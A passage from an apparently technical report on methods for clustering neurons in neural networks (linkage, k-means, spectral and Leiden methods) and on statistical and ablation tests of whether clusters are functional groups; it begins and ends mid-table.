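| **a** | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| **b** | | 0.3 | −0.2 |
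| **c** | | | −0.8 |

Neurons a and b rise and fall together. Neurons c and d are also closely related, but d tends to be low when c is high. The other pairs are only weakly correlated.

### Average linkage and opposite signs

Agglomerative clustering begins with each neuron in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. Average linkage defines the distance between two clusters as the mean distance over all pairs with one neuron in each. The merges form a tree, and the researcher cuts the tree at a chosen distance, keeping only the merges below it. Dalvi and colleagues use average linkage with the distance $1-|r|$. NeuroX uses the same linkage and distance by default and cuts the tree at 0.5.

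By this distance, a and b are 0.1 apart and c and d are 0.2 apart, so these pairs merge first. The remaining distances are 0.8 (a to c), 0.9 (a to d), 0.7 (b to c) and 0.8 (b to d). Their mean is 0.8, which is above the cut, so the final clusters are {a, b} and {c, d}.

With the distance $1-r$, neurons a and b are still 0.1 apart, but c and d are now 1.8 apart. The next merge would add c to {a, b} at an average distance of (0.8 + 0.7)/2 = 0.75. That is above the cutoff of 0.5, so the clusters are {a, b}, {c} and {d}. A cut at 0.78 would give {a, b, c} and {d}, which groups c with two neurons it is only weakly correlated with and separates it from d, even though c and d have a correlation of $-0.8$.

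Whether c and d belong in the same cluster depends on the purpose. They do if the aim is to find neurons that carry the same information, or if the neurons are gated, since the sign of a gated neuron's activation is arbitrary. But if the clusters will become experts that a model can skip, c and d should be in separate clusters, because an expert containing both would be needed on almost every token. When grouping neurons by their effect on the output, the output vectors matter too, because if c and d have opposite output vectors, a rise in c and a fall in d push the model in the same direction.

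Dalvi and colleagues describe their threshold as the maximum distance between any two neurons in a cluster, but average linkage limits only the mean distance between two clusters when they merge. In the example with a cut at 0.78, a and c share a cluster although they are 0.8 apart. At a threshold of 0.7, one of the values Dalvi and colleagues use, two clusters can merge when the absolute correlation between their neurons averages only 0.3, so the resulting cluster contains related neurons rather than duplicates.

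Average linkage tends to find compact clusters, which can differ in size, and it leaves unusual neurons on their own. It requires the distance between every pair of neurons, so the computation grows at least with the square of the number of neurons, which usually limits it to single layers of a large model. Merges are never undone, so a neuron that joins a cluster early stays there even if a better one forms later.

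### k-means and why it works on correlation

The k-means algorithm treats each neuron's row of activations as a point in space. The researcher chooses the number of clusters, $k$, and the algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Pick $k$ starting centres, usually at random.
2. Assign each neuron to the nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the mean of its neurons.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no neuron changes cluster.

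The objective is to minimise the total squared distance between neurons and their cluster centres. Each round lowers this total or leaves it unchanged, but the algorithm can get stuck in a poor solution, so researchers usually run it from several starting points and keep the best result.

Nothing in these steps mentions correlation. The connection comes from standardising the activations. For each neuron, subtract its mean over the $T$ tokens and divide by its standard deviation:

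$$z_{i,t}=\frac{a_{i,t}-\bar a_i}{s_i},\qquad s_i^2=\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (a_{i,t}-\bar a_i)^2$$

The squares of each neuron's standardised activations now sum to $T$, and the products for neurons $i$ and $j$ sum to $T r_{ij}$. The squared distance between the two neurons is therefore

$$\sum_t (z_{i,t}-z_{j,t})^2=\sum_t z_{i,t}^2+\sum_t z_{j,t}^2-2\sum_t z_{i,t}z_{j,t}=2T(1-r_{ij})$$

The squared Euclidean distance between two neurons' standardised activations over $T$ tokens is 0 for a correlation of 1, $2T$ for a correlation of 0 and $4T$, the maximum, for a correlation of −1. So k-means on standardised activations groups neurons by signed correlation. Without standardising, k-means would mostly group neurons by how strongly they fire, so a neuron and a copy of it with activations ten times as large could end up in different clusters.

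The total squared distance to the centres can also be written in terms of pairs, which shows what k-means does to the four neurons:

$$J=\sum_{C}\frac{2T}{|C|}\sum_{\{i,j\}\subset C}(1-r_{ij})$$

Here $C$ runs over the clusters and $|C|$ is the number of neurons in each. With $k=2$, the objective is $0.1T+1.8T=1.9T$ for the division into {a, b} and {c, d}. For {a, b, c} and {d} it is $\tfrac{2}{3}T(0.1+0.8+0.7)\approx1.07T$, the lowest of any division into two. Requiring two clusters therefore puts c with a and b, which average linkage with a cut at 0.5 did not do.

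Each round of k-means compares every neuron with every centre, so the amount of computation grows with the number of neurons, the number of clusters and the length of the rows. K-means doesn't need the full matrix of pairs, which makes it practical for whole models. Before clustering, Yu and colleagues shorten the rows with principal component analysis, which replaces many correlated columns with fewer combined ones. For some of the slower algorithms, they first use k-means to reduce the neurons to 10,000 centres and then cluster the centres. The slower algorithm can't separate neurons that share a centre.

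k-means favours round clusters of similar spread. The boundary between two clusters lies halfway between their centres, so a large, loose group next to a small, tight one will lose some of its outer members to it.

### Forcing clusters to be the same size

Balanced k-means requires all clusters to have the same number of neurons. In step 2, each centre has a fixed number of places, and the algorithm assigns neurons to places to minimise the total squared distance. A neuron may not join its nearest centre, because that centre may be full. An exact solution takes time proportional to the cube of the number of neurons, though faster approximations exist. In *MoEfication*, Zhang and colleagues apply balanced k-means to input weights because equal-sized experts are easier to run in parallel.

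When the four neurons must form two clusters of two, balanced k-means on the standardised activations separates a and b, even though their correlation is 0.9. Keeping them together would put c and d in the same cluster, and that division, {a, b} and {c, d}, has a k-means objective of $1.9T$, as before. The objective for {a, d} and {b, c} is lower, at $1.1T+0.7T=1.8T$.

The same four neurons have now produced four answers:

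| Method | Clusters |
|---|---|
| Average linkage on $1-\lvert r\rvert$, cut at 0.5 | {a, b}, {c, d} |
| Average linkage on $1-r$, cut at 0.5 | {a, b}, {c}, {d} |
| k-means, $k=2$ | {a, b, c}, {d} |
| Balanced k-means, $k=2$ | {a, d}, {b, c} |

Results on real data may be less sensitive to the choice of algorithm. Dalvi and colleagues report in a footnote that they also tried k-means and DBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense regions, and saw no noticeable difference in the clusters. This is weak evidence because they give no measure of the agreement. Still, we would expect this result if a model contains many groups of nearly identical neurons, which any algorithm should find. The choice matters more for neurons that are only loosely related.

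### Spectral clustering

Other algorithms work on a graph in which each node is a neuron and each edge is weighted by the similarity of the two neurons it connects. *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (von Luxburg, 2007) describes several ways to build one: connecting all pairs, only pairs closer than some distance, or only each neuron's nearest neighbours. The weights can't be negative, so negative correlations need to be changed first. Taking absolute values would keep c and d connected, while replacing negative correlations with zero would leave d with no edges.

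The cut of a division is the total weight of the edges it severs. Minimizing the cut favors dividing the graph where the edges are weakest, but the result is often useless. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) points out that putting every node on one side gives a cut of zero. Even if both sides must contain at least one node, the smallest cut often separates a single node from the rest, according to von Luxburg.

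Suppose a layer has two groups of 1,000 neurons, with a similarity of 0.3 between neurons in the same group and 0.01 between neurons in different groups. Separating the groups cuts a million edges with a total weight of 10,000, while separating a single neuron from the rest cuts 1,999 edges with a total weight of about 310. The minimum cut therefore isolates one neuron instead of separating the two groups, even though the groups are clear.

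The normalised cut corrects this by dividing by the size of each side:

$$\mathrm{Ncut}(A,B)=\frac{\mathrm{cut}(A,B)}{\mathrm{vol}(A)}+\frac{\mathrm{cut}(A,B)}{\mathrm{vol}(B)}$$

The volume $\mathrm{vol}(A)$ is the sum, over the neurons in $A$, of the total weight of each neuron's edges. In the example, separating the two groups has a normalised cut of about 0.065, against 1.0005 for separating one neuron. If a walker moves from neuron to neuron, choosing each edge with a probability proportional to its weight, each term in the normalised cut is the chance that a walker on that side crosses to the other in one step. This chance is about 3% for each of the two groups and 100% for the single neuron.

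Finding the division with the lowest normalised cut is too hard to do exactly on large graphs, so spectral clustering solves an easier problem. Let $W$ be the matrix of edge weights and $D$ a diagonal matrix with each neuron's total edge weight. The graph Laplacian is $L=D-W$, and for any list of numbers $f$ with one entry per neuron,

$$f^{\top}Lf=\frac12\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}(f_i-f_j)^2$$

This is small when strongly connected neurons have similar numbers. The algorithm finds the $k$ best lists, which are the solutions of $Lf=\lambda Df$ with the smallest $\lambda$. Each neuron then has $k$ numbers, one from each list, and ordinary k-means on these numbers gives the clusters. If the graph has $k$ parts with no connections between them, all the neurons in a part get identical numbers, so k-means separates the parts easily.

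Spectral clustering can find long or irregular clusters that k-means would split, because two neurons can share a cluster through a chain of similar neurons without being similar to each other. This is useful if the chain reflects a real function and misleading otherwise. Dividing by volume also favours clusters with similar total edge weight, which can merge small groups into larger ones. For a whole layer with all pairs connected, finding the $k$ lists takes a lot of computation, but keeping only each neuron's nearest neighbours greatly reduces it.

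Spectral clustering solves an easier version of the graph-cutting problem, and its solution isn't guaranteed to be close to the best cut. Von Luxburg describes a family of ladder-shaped graphs that can be split evenly by cutting two edges. On a ladder with 400 nodes, a simpler version of spectral clustering cuts 100 edges instead. Neuron graphs probably don't look like ladders, but a clean-looking result may still be far from the best cut.

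### Partitioning a graph into equal parts

Zhang and colleagues use a different graph method to split a layer into experts by co-activation. It looks for parts of equal size with as little edge weight as possible between them, in three phases:

1. Merge neurons with strong edges into "super neurons", which makes the graph smaller.
2. Split the small graph in two and swap super neurons between the halves whenever that lowers the weight of the severed edges. Keep halving until there are enough parts.
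3. Expand the super neurons into the original neurons and continue swapping.

Working on a reduced graph makes this fast, and the equal sizes suit the hardware. Zhang and colleagues chose 32 neurons per expert as a compromise, and did not base the number on how the model's neurons are organised. Smaller experts would increase the computation needed to decide which ones to run, while larger experts would contain more neurons that are inactive on a given input.

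They also measured the share of the graph's total edge weight that the partition cut. In T5-Large, after training on a sentiment task, this share was below 0.001 in every decoder layer, whereas a random split into 128 experts would cut about 99% of the pairs. The low share does not establish that most neurons fall into clear groups, because the edges weight each joint activation by its strength. A few dozen neurons that fire strongly on nearly every input could account for most of the total weight, and placing them in one or two experts would be enough to make the share tiny, even if the other neurons had no clear groups.

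### Leiden communities

Leiden, a community detection algorithm, does not need the number of clusters in advance. Shilov and colleagues use it with an objective called the Constant Potts Model, which Traag, Van Dooren and Nesterov (2011), in *Narrow scope for resolution-limit-free community detection*, introduced. The objective is to maximise

$$H=\sum_C\left[e_C-\gamma\,\frac{n_C(n_C-1)}{2}\right]$$

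Here $e_C$ is the total edge weight inside community $C$, $n_C$ is its number of neurons, and the fraction is its number of pairs. Each pair adds its edge weight to $H$ and subtracts the resolution $\gamma$, so merging two communities raises $H$ only if the average weight between their neurons exceeds $\gamma$. With $|r|$ as the weight and $\gamma=0.5$, the four neurons form {a, b} and {c, d}. The average weight between these communities is 0.2, so lowering $\gamma$ below 0.2 merges them. Average linkage on $1-|r|$, cut at $1-\gamma$, applies the same merging rule, but Leiden can also move neurons between communities after a merge.

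The algorithm runs in three phases:

1. Begin with each neuron in its own community, and move single neurons to other communities while this raises $H$.
2. Within each community, start again from single neurons and merge them only where they are well connected. This can split a community into several parts.
3. Treat each part as one node in a smaller graph and return to phase 1. Stop when nothing changes.

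Phase 2 fixes a fault in Louvain, an older and very popular algorithm that lacks this phase. A neuron can be the only link between two halves of a community. If Louvain moves that neuron elsewhere, the halves may stay in one community even though no edge connects them. Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018), in *From Louvain to Leiden*, found that up to 25% of Louvain's communities were badly connected and up to 16% were completely disconnected. Leiden guarantees connected communities. A disconnected community would suggest that unconnected sets of neurons share a function.

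Many applications of these algorithms maximise modularity instead, which compares the edges inside each community with the number expected if connections were random but each node kept its total edge weight. Maximising modularity can miss small communities in large graphs. Traag and colleagues illustrate this with a ring of fully connected groups, each joined to the next by a single edge. For groups of five nodes, maximising modularity merges neighbouring groups once the ring has more than 22 groups, even though the groups themselves are unchanged. The Constant Potts Model keeps them separate whenever $\gamma$ is above 0.04, regardless of the ring's length. Adding layers to a neuron graph could therefore merge groups in the existing layers if modularity is used.

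Modularity does have the advantage that its comparison with chance corrects for neurons with strong edges to everything. The Constant Potts Model makes no such correction, so it needs edge weights that already account for activation frequency, such as Shilov and colleagues' z-scores.

Leiden favours dense communities but places no limit on their size, and neurons without strong connections remain in clusters of their own. It needs only the edges the researcher keeps, so it can handle very large graphs. Traag, Waltman and van Eck ran it on a graph with 374,511 nodes, not far from the number of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, and about 80 edges per node. Choosing $\gamma$ is a harder problem.

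### Clustering neurons and texts together

The methods described so far return sets of neurons, and the researcher must then find which texts activate them. Co-clustering groups the rows and columns of the activation matrix at the same time, so each set of neurons comes with a set of texts.

One version, spectral co-clustering, builds a graph with two kinds of node, neurons and texts. Each edge connects a neuron to a text and is weighted by the neuron's activation on that text, so activations must not be negative. The algorithm then looks for a low normalised cut, much as ordinary spectral clustering does. On the small activation matrix at the start of this report, the best division into two puts neurons 1 and 2 with the French tokens *Le*, *chat* and *noir*, and neurons 3 and 4 with the other tokens, *The*, *cat* and *7*. This cuts only the edges for neuron 4's weak activations on *Le* and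 *chat*. The graph has no edges between neurons, so it stays small when there are few texts, however many pairs of neurons there are.

Yu and colleagues use spectral co-clustering as a baseline for their own method, which alternates between reassigning neurons and reassigning texts. Both methods favour blocks of neurons that are strongly active on a particular set of texts. The texts make a cluster easier to describe, but each text can belong to only one cluster. For example, a Python tutorial in French has to be grouped with either code or French, and the activations it produces in the other cluster's neurons count against the result.

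### Choosing the number of clusters

The objective that a clustering algorithm optimises can't be used to choose the number of clusters, $k$. The lowest possible k-means total of squared distances falls with every extra cluster and reaches zero when each neuron has its own. The lowest possible normalised cut never falls when a cluster is added, so it always favours the smallest $k$ allowed. Several other measures are designed to avoid these biases.

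The silhouette compares each neuron's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the next closest one:

$$s_i=\frac{q_i-p_i}{\max(p_i,q_i)}$$

Here $p_i$ is the mean distance from neuron $i$ to the other neurons in its cluster, and $q_i$ is its mean distance to the neurons in the nearest other cluster. The score is close to 1 for a neuron much closer to its own cluster than to any other, and negative for one that is closer on average to another cluster. With the distance $1-|r|$, grouping the four neurons into {a, b} and {c, d} gives an average silhouette of 0.81. Splitting c from d lowers it to 0.43, since a neuron alone in its cluster scores 0 by convention.

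Real neurons will usually score much lower. The semantic-role neurons mentioned earlier have average correlations of 0.24 within a role and 0.10 across roles. With the distance $1-r$, their silhouette would be about 0.16, even though the roles are known to be real. A low score therefore doesn't prove that a cluster is meaningless. The silhouette also requires at least two clusters, so it can't detect when a single cluster would be best.

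The gap statistic can. It runs the same algorithm on artificial data without clusters and compares the totals:

$$\mathrm{Gap}(k)=\overline{\log J_{\mathrm{ref}}(k)}-\log J(k)$$

The bar stands for an average over many artificial datasets. A large gap means $k$ clusters fit the real data much better than they fit data with no clusters. The usual rule is to choose the smallest $k$ whose gap is at least the gap for $k+1$, after allowing for simulation error.

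The result then depends on the artificial data. Shuffling each neuron's activations separately removes all correlation between neurons, and almost any real layer will score better than that, even if its neurons form one continuous spread. A random rotation, like the one in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, is a stricter comparison. It keeps the broad patterns in the layer's activity but spreads them over mixtures of neurons, which breaks up clusters of individual neurons.

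A third check is stability. The researcher splits the texts into two halves, clusters the neurons on each half, and measures how well the two partitions agree. Two random partitions of a layer of 14,336 neurons into 448 clusters of 32 agree on about 99.6% of neuron pairs, because nearly all pairs are in different clusters in both partitions. The adjusted Rand index corrects for this chance agreement, so that random partitions score about 0 and identical ones score 1. Keeping each document entirely in one half prevents near-identical text from inflating the score. Repeating the clustering with different random starts also helps, since the results of k-means and Leiden depend on them.

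One resolution may not suit every group. Kumpula, Saramäki and colleagues argue in *Limited resolution in complex network community detection with Potts model approach* that no known principle determines the resolution in advance, and they doubt that any single global objective can find all the communities when their sizes vary widely. Shilov and colleagues therefore ran Leiden at 14 resolutions and pooled the communities from six of them. The pooled communities explained nearly twice as many prompts as those from the best single resolution. If their z-scores follow the formula in the previous section, the lowest of the six resolutions, 32, requires an average phi of only about 0.01 between a community's neurons, while the highest, 1,024, requires about 0.32. Pooling also lets a neuron appear in several candidate groups, but it produces many more candidates, and some will pass a weak test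 by chance.

They picked the six resolutions by how well the communities performed in causal tests, and repeating the search on separate prompts gave the same six. Causal tests are a better basis for this choice than a silhouette score because they measure how well the clusters serve their purpose. Dalvi and colleagues similarly use a strict threshold of 0.3 to examine the most redundant neurons and a looser one of 0.7 to see how many they can remove. Internal measures are most useful when no such test is available or when there are too many settings to test each one.

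### When the data have no clusters

If all the neurons in a layer are uncorrelated, every pair is the same distance apart, and every partition of $n$ neurons into $k$ clusters has the same k-means total, $T(n-k)$. In a real sample, small chance correlations make some partitions score slightly better than others, and k-means still returns the $k$ clusters requested. Average linkage with a cut at 0.5 would put each neuron in its own cluster, as would Leiden with $\gamma=0.5$ and absolute correlations as weights. Methods with a threshold are safer for exploring a model because they can leave neurons ungrouped.

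A continuous spread is harder to detect. For example, neurons that respond to numbers might each respond most strongly to a slightly different size. If they are ordered by that size, neighbours correlate strongly and distant neurons don't correlate at all. With $k=5$, k-means will cut this sequence into five stretches, perhaps at nearly the same points every time. The clusters would be stable and easy to label ("small numbers", "large numbers"), but the boundaries between them would not exist in the model.

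Forcing clusters to be the same size distorts real groups. If a layer contains a group of 100 similar neurons and another of 10, experts of 32 neurons must split the larger group and fill out the smaller one with at least 22 unrelated neurons. Without this constraint, cluster sizes can become very uneven. Yu and colleagues measure balance with a score that drops sharply if any cluster has few neurons or few texts. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, k-means reached about 70% of the score for equal sizes with five clusters, but only about 10% with 20. Tiny clusters lower the score whether they are real specialised groups or just outliers.

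### Clustering by input weights instead

A researcher can also cluster neurons by their input weights instead of their activations. Neurons with similar input weights should respond to similar inputs, and the weights are available without running any text through the model. Each neuron is then described by a few thousand numbers instead of one for each of perhaps a million tokens.

How closely the two approaches agree depends on the inputs the layer receives. Before the nonlinearity, the correlation between neurons $i$ and $j$ is

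$$\frac{k_i^{\top}\Sigma\,k_j}{\sqrt{k_i^{\top}\Sigma\,k_i}\,\sqrt{k_j^{\top}\Sigma\,k_j}}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the layer's inputs. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, this is just the cosine similarity of the weights. Otherwise the two can differ completely. Neurons with input weights $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ have a cosine similarity of 0, but if the two input coordinates are always equal, their activations are identical. Neurons with weights $(1,10)$ and $(1,-10)$ have a cosine similarity of −0.98, but if the second coordinate never changes, their correlation before the nonlinearity is 1.

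Comparing neurons by their input weights has other problems. Two neurons can have identical input weights but different biases, so that one fires on a fifth of all tokens and the other almost never. A gated neuron has two sets of input weights, and it isn't obvious how to combine them. Neurons in different layers are also harder to compare because the layers receive different inputs.

*MoEfication* compares the two approaches. Zhang and colleagues split T5-Large into experts in three ways and trained a small network to pick the experts for each input, with 20% of the feed-forward neurons in use at a time. The table shows accuracy on SST-2 (sentiment), MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) and RACE (reading comprehension).

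| How neurons were grouped | SST-2 | MNLI | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no experts | 96.2 | 89.5 | 81.3 |
| At random | 94.1 | 84.1 | 75.0 |
| Input weights, balanced k-means | 95.9 | 87.5 | 78.7 |
| Co-activation, graph partitioning | 95.4 | 87.5 | 79.0 |

Grouping neurons by co-activation and grouping them by input weights both beat random grouping, and they performed about equally well. The gap was larger with a simpler way of picking experts, which compares the input with each expert's average weights. Co-activation then scored 92.2, 81.4 and 71.0, against 86.7, 66.3 and 63.6 for input weights. With this method, grouping by weights did worse than random grouping on SST-2 and MNLI. However, the experiment changed the algorithm along with the data, so the difference might come from graph partitioning rather than from co-activation.

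Activations are more direct evidence of what neurons respond to in practice, but they depend on the texts the researcher chose, while weights don't. If neurons cluster together by both activations and weights, their similarity is less likely to come from the choice of texts.

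## Testing whether a cluster is a functional group

A cluster counts as a functional group only if it passes tests that the clustering algorithm did not already guarantee. Here are seven, roughly from weakest to strongest:

| Test | A pass shows | A fail shows |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrence on held-out texts | The neurons' similarity is not an accident of the sample | The similarity was noise, or is specific to the first texts |
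| Stability of the partition | The boundaries don't depend on the sample or the random start | Some boundaries are arbitrary, though individual clusters may be sound |
| Matched random groups | The cluster differs from other neurons of the same kind | Its score is normal for such neurons |
| Untrained model | Training produced the structure | The texts and the architecture are enough to produce it |
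| Enrichment | The cluster has more neurons selective for a known function than chance allows | It does something else, or nothing |
| Necessity | The model's prediction depends on the cluster | The model doesn't use it, or other neurons can replace it |
| Sufficiency | The prediction needs little else from the tested layers | Other neurons there take part |

### Recurrence and stability

To test recurrence, a researcher keeps the cluster fixed and measures its neurons' similarity on new documents. Similarity normally drops somewhat even for a real cluster, because the algorithm picked the pairs that looked most alike the first time. Suppose the pairs in a cluster have an average correlation of 0.30 on the first texts, and pairs outside it average 0.02 on the new ones. The cluster recurs if its pairs still average 0.25 on the new texts, but it was noise if they average 0.03. The type of new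 text also matters. Shilov and colleagues test their groups on a further ten million prompts from the same mix of sources, which shows that the groups recur across prompts but not that they would recur in other kinds of text, such as novels.

To measure stability, a researcher uses the adjusted Rand index to compare partitions from different texts or random starts. Let $P$ be the number of neuron pairs that share a cluster in the first partition, $Q$ the number in the second, $S$ the number that share one in both, and $M$ the number of all pairs. The index is

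$$\mathrm{ARI}=\frac{S-E}{\tfrac12(P+Q)-E},\qquad E=\frac{PQ}{M}$$

where $E$ is the value of $S$ expected by chance. Take six neurons, first split into {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6} and then into {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6}. Here $P=6$, $Q=7$, $S=4$ and $M=15$, so $E=2.8$ and the index is 1.2/3.7, or about 0.32. The two partitions treat 10 of the 15 pairs the same way, but much of that agreement is due to chance.

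The index describes the whole partition, which can be unstable even if a few of its clusters reappear in every run. The stability of a single cluster can be measured by finding its best match in the new partition and dividing the number of neurons the two clusters share by the number that belong to at least one of them. This overlap measures sensitivity to the random start if only that changed between runs, or to the choice of texts if only they changed. Neither comparison detects whether the neurons are spread continuously instead of forming separate groups.

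### Matched random groups

Ablating any group of neurons will have some effect, and ablating a large group will usually have more. The cluster should therefore be compared with groups of the same size from the same layers. These groups should also match the cluster in firing frequency, because removing neurons that are active on most tokens tends to do more damage. One way to build such a group is to replace each neuron in the cluster with a random neuron from its layer that is active on about the same share of tokens.

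Shilov and colleagues compared their six neurons for vowels after *an* with six random neurons, and ablating the random ones barely changed most predictions. This is a weak baseline because most neurons have little influence on any one prediction. A stricter test would compare the six with neurons that are strongly active on *an* for other reasons.

Hod and colleagues compared each cluster with 19 random sets of neurons of the same size from the same layer, but did not match the sets for frequency. Their networks were image classifiers, ranging from a small one with four layers of 256 neurons, trained on handwritten digits, to large ones trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs. They used spectral clustering with 16 clusters for the smaller networks and 32 for the large ones, then split clusters that spanned several layers into one part per layer.

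They measured importance by removing a cluster and recording the drop in accuracy. For coherence, they searched for an image that made the cluster's neurons respond as strongly as possible, on the reasoning that neurons involved in detecting related features can all respond to one image. They ranked each cluster among its 19 random sets and combined the ranks of a network's $n$ clusters into

$$F=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i$$

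where $p_i$ is 0.025 for a cluster that beats all 19 sets and 0.975 for one that loses to all of them. Chance gives an average $F$ of 0.98. They also computed an average effect, which runs from 0 to 2 and equals 1 if the clusters score the same as the random sets. These are the results for clusters built from activations one layer at a time:

| Network | Importance: $F$ | Importance: effect | Coherence: $F$ | Coherence: effect |
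|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | 1.69 | 0.93 | 1.36 | 1.03 |
| Small convolutional, digits | 1.46 | 0.94 | 1.05 | 0.93 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 1.56 | 0.96 | 2.67 | 1.38 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 1.66 | 1.06 | 1.85 | 1.06 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | not tested | not tested | 2.01 | 1.08 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.31 | 0.98 | not tested | not tested |

Every $F$ for importance is significantly above chance, but the average effect exceeds 1 only in VGG-16. The two measures can differ because $F$ gives far more weight to clusters that do well. If half the clusters were more important than all their random sets and the other half were less important than all of theirs, $F$ would be about 1.86, even though a typical cluster would be no more important than a random set. A significant $F$ for a partition is therefore weak evidence that a given cluster in it is important.

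The coherence scores are high everywhere except in the small convolutional network. For activation-based clusters, the high scores are partly circular, since neurons with correlated activations are the ones that a single image can drive together. However, clusters that Hod and colleagues built from VGG-16's weights, without using activations, scored about as well (1.90 and 1.08), so circularity doesn't fully explain the scores. Removing a cluster spread the damage more evenly over the classes than removing a random set of neurons did, which indicates that the clusters were not specialised by class.

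Redundant neurons could also explain high scores, because near-copies respond alike and may matter a lot together. Hod and colleagues tested this with versions of the CIFAR-10 network trained without weight penalties or dropout, which switches off random neurons during training so that the network learns not to rely on any one of them. These versions should contain fewer copies. If redundancy explained the high scores, the average effect for importance should have fallen, but it rose from 0.96 to 1.05.

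### Comparison with an untrained model

Neurons in an untrained model can look specialised even though their weights are random. A neuron whose input weights happen to suit the tokens *le* and *les* will fire mostly on French text. Two such neurons will correlate, so a clustering algorithm may group them. The control is to run the same texts and algorithm on a model with the same architecture and random weights. An untrained model can reveal a lot about its inputs. In *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, simple classifiers that read a model's internal vectors reached 84% accuracy with a random model, compared with 94% with a trained one.

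Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024), in *Modularity in Transformers*, compared the trained language model Mistral 7B with a randomly initialised version. For each of several kinds of text, they selected the feed-forward neurons most active on it relative to general text, then measured how much the selections overlapped. Kinds of text that shared many neurons in the trained model also tended to share many in the random one. Most of the extreme overlaps were smaller in the trained model, except between related kinds of text such as two collections of medical papers. They also clustered neurons by their input weights and found that the selected neurons were concentrated in fewer clusters in the trained model than in the random one, especially in early and late layers. They used only one random initialisation, so it is unclear how much the baseline varies.

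### Enrichment for a known function

Suppose a layer has 4,096 neurons in 16 clusters of 256, and 41 of these neurons, the top 1%, are selective for some function, such as detecting negation. By chance, each cluster should hold 41/16 of them, or about 2.6. If one cluster holds ten, the hypergeometric distribution gives the probability of a count at least that high when the 41 neurons are scattered at random:

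$$P(X\ge 10)=\sum_{k=10}^{41}\frac{\binom{41}{k}\binom{4055}{256-k}}{\binom{4096}{256}}\approx 0.00015$$

The numerator is the number of ways to fill a cluster with $k$ selective neurons and $256-k$ others, and the denominator is the number of ways to fill it with any 256 neurons. The term for exactly ten selective neurons is 0.000125, and the terms for more than ten add only 0.000027.

A probability of 0.00015 looks decisive, but it applies to one cluster and one function chosen in advance. A researcher who checks every cluster for many functions has many chances to find a high count. The Bonferroni correction multiplies the probability by the number of tests:

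| Clusters × functions | Tests | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 1 | 0.00015 |
| 16 × 1 | 16 | 0.0024 |
| 16 × 20 | 320 | 0.049 |
| 16 × 576 | 9,216 | 1 |

The last row uses the 576 narrow functions that Zhang and colleagues constructed for T5 and another model, such as telling two senses of a word apart. Testing each function on all 16 clusters takes 9,216 tests, so chance alone should produce about 1.4 clusters with ten or more selective neurons. After correction for the number of tests, a cluster would need 12 to pass at the usual 0.05 level. The uncorrected test is much too lenient because a cluster passes with only six, which has a probability of 0.04, and about half the time at least one of the 16 clusters will reach six by chance.

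Bonferroni is strict when many clusters really are enriched. Hod and colleagues instead use the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false positives among the results that pass. It sorts the $m$ probabilities from smallest to largest, finds the last position $j$ where the probability is at most $0.05\,j/m$, and accepts every result up to that position. Among 9,216 tests, a probability of 0.00015 would pass if at least 28 other results were as strong.

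Adding up counts over related functions can also let too many random clusters pass the test. Suppose 100 functions all have the same 41 selective neurons, and a cluster's expected total by chance is about 256. Under a test that treats the functions as independent, any total above about 305 would be significant at the 0.001 level. But a cluster that holds four of the 41 neurons has a total of 400, and about a quarter of random clusters hold four or more, so about a quarter would pass instead of one in a thousand. Zhang and colleagues add up counts like this, and random partitions of trained T5 passed their test far too often, so the useful comparison is between the real partition and random partitions of the same model.

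Enrichment is also weaker evidence of a functional group when the clusters were built from activations. If 41 neurons all fire on negated sentences and the clustering texts contain many such sentences, the neurons' activations will correlate and the algorithm is likely to group them. The enrichment test then shows only that the algorithm worked. The test is more informative for clusters built from weights, or from texts that rarely involve the labelled function.

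### Neurons that respond alike may act differently

In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) tested whether neurons that respond to the same things also affect the output in the same way. They trained 270 small networks to recognise handwritten digits, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, using 30 settings for dropout and weight penalties. They excluded 21 networks with accuracy below 80%, which left 249, and added 500 untrained networks for comparison.

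They measured similarity between neurons in eight ways. Half were "upstream" measures, which depend on what drives the neurons, such as the absolute correlation of their activations. The other half were "downstream" measures, which depend on what the neurons do to the output. One of these is

$$S_{ij}=\frac1K\left|\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\partial y}{\partial h_i}\cdot\frac{\partial y}{\partial h_j}\right|$$

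where $h_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, $y$ is the list of ten output scores, and the sum runs over $K$ images. Two neurons are similar by this measure if small changes to their activations move the output scores in the same direction or in exactly opposite directions. Another downstream measure uses second derivatives, which reveal whether changing one neuron alters how much the other matters to the network's error.

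Lange and colleagues then clustered each layer by maximising modularity and compared the partitions. Upstream measures mostly produced partitions similar to one another, and so did downstream measures, but there was little agreement between upstream and downstream partitions. Much of the agreement among downstream measures was already present in the untrained networks, while agreement among upstream measures appeared only with training. Training also slightly reduced the disagreement between upstream and downstream measures.

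They had also expected dropout to lower modularity, but dropout raised it more than any other setting they tried. The neurons within each cluster became near-copies of each other, while the number of clusters barely changed. A high modularity score can therefore be a sign of redundancy.

Neither Lange and colleagues nor Hod and colleagues studied large language models. Their digit networks are tiny, and derivatives describe only small changes to one neuron's activation, which may not predict the effect of removing a whole group. Matched random groups, untrained controls and a comparison of upstream with downstream clusters all make sense for a transformer, so the methods carry over easily, but the numerical results don't. The gap between upstream and downstream clusters does have a cause that is also present in transformers, where a neuron's activations don't depend on its output vector.

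### Necessity, and what ablation puts in a neuron's place

Shilov and colleagues count a group as necessary on a prompt if ablating it shifts the prediction by a KL divergence of at least 0.7. The result depends on what replaces the activations: zero, the neuron's mean, or its value on another input (resampled ablation). Neuron 4 in the invented matrix near the start of this report has activations 1, 2, 0, 4, 4 and 4, with a mean of 2.5. Here is what each method does to it on two tokens:

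| Token | Original | Zero | Mean | Resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
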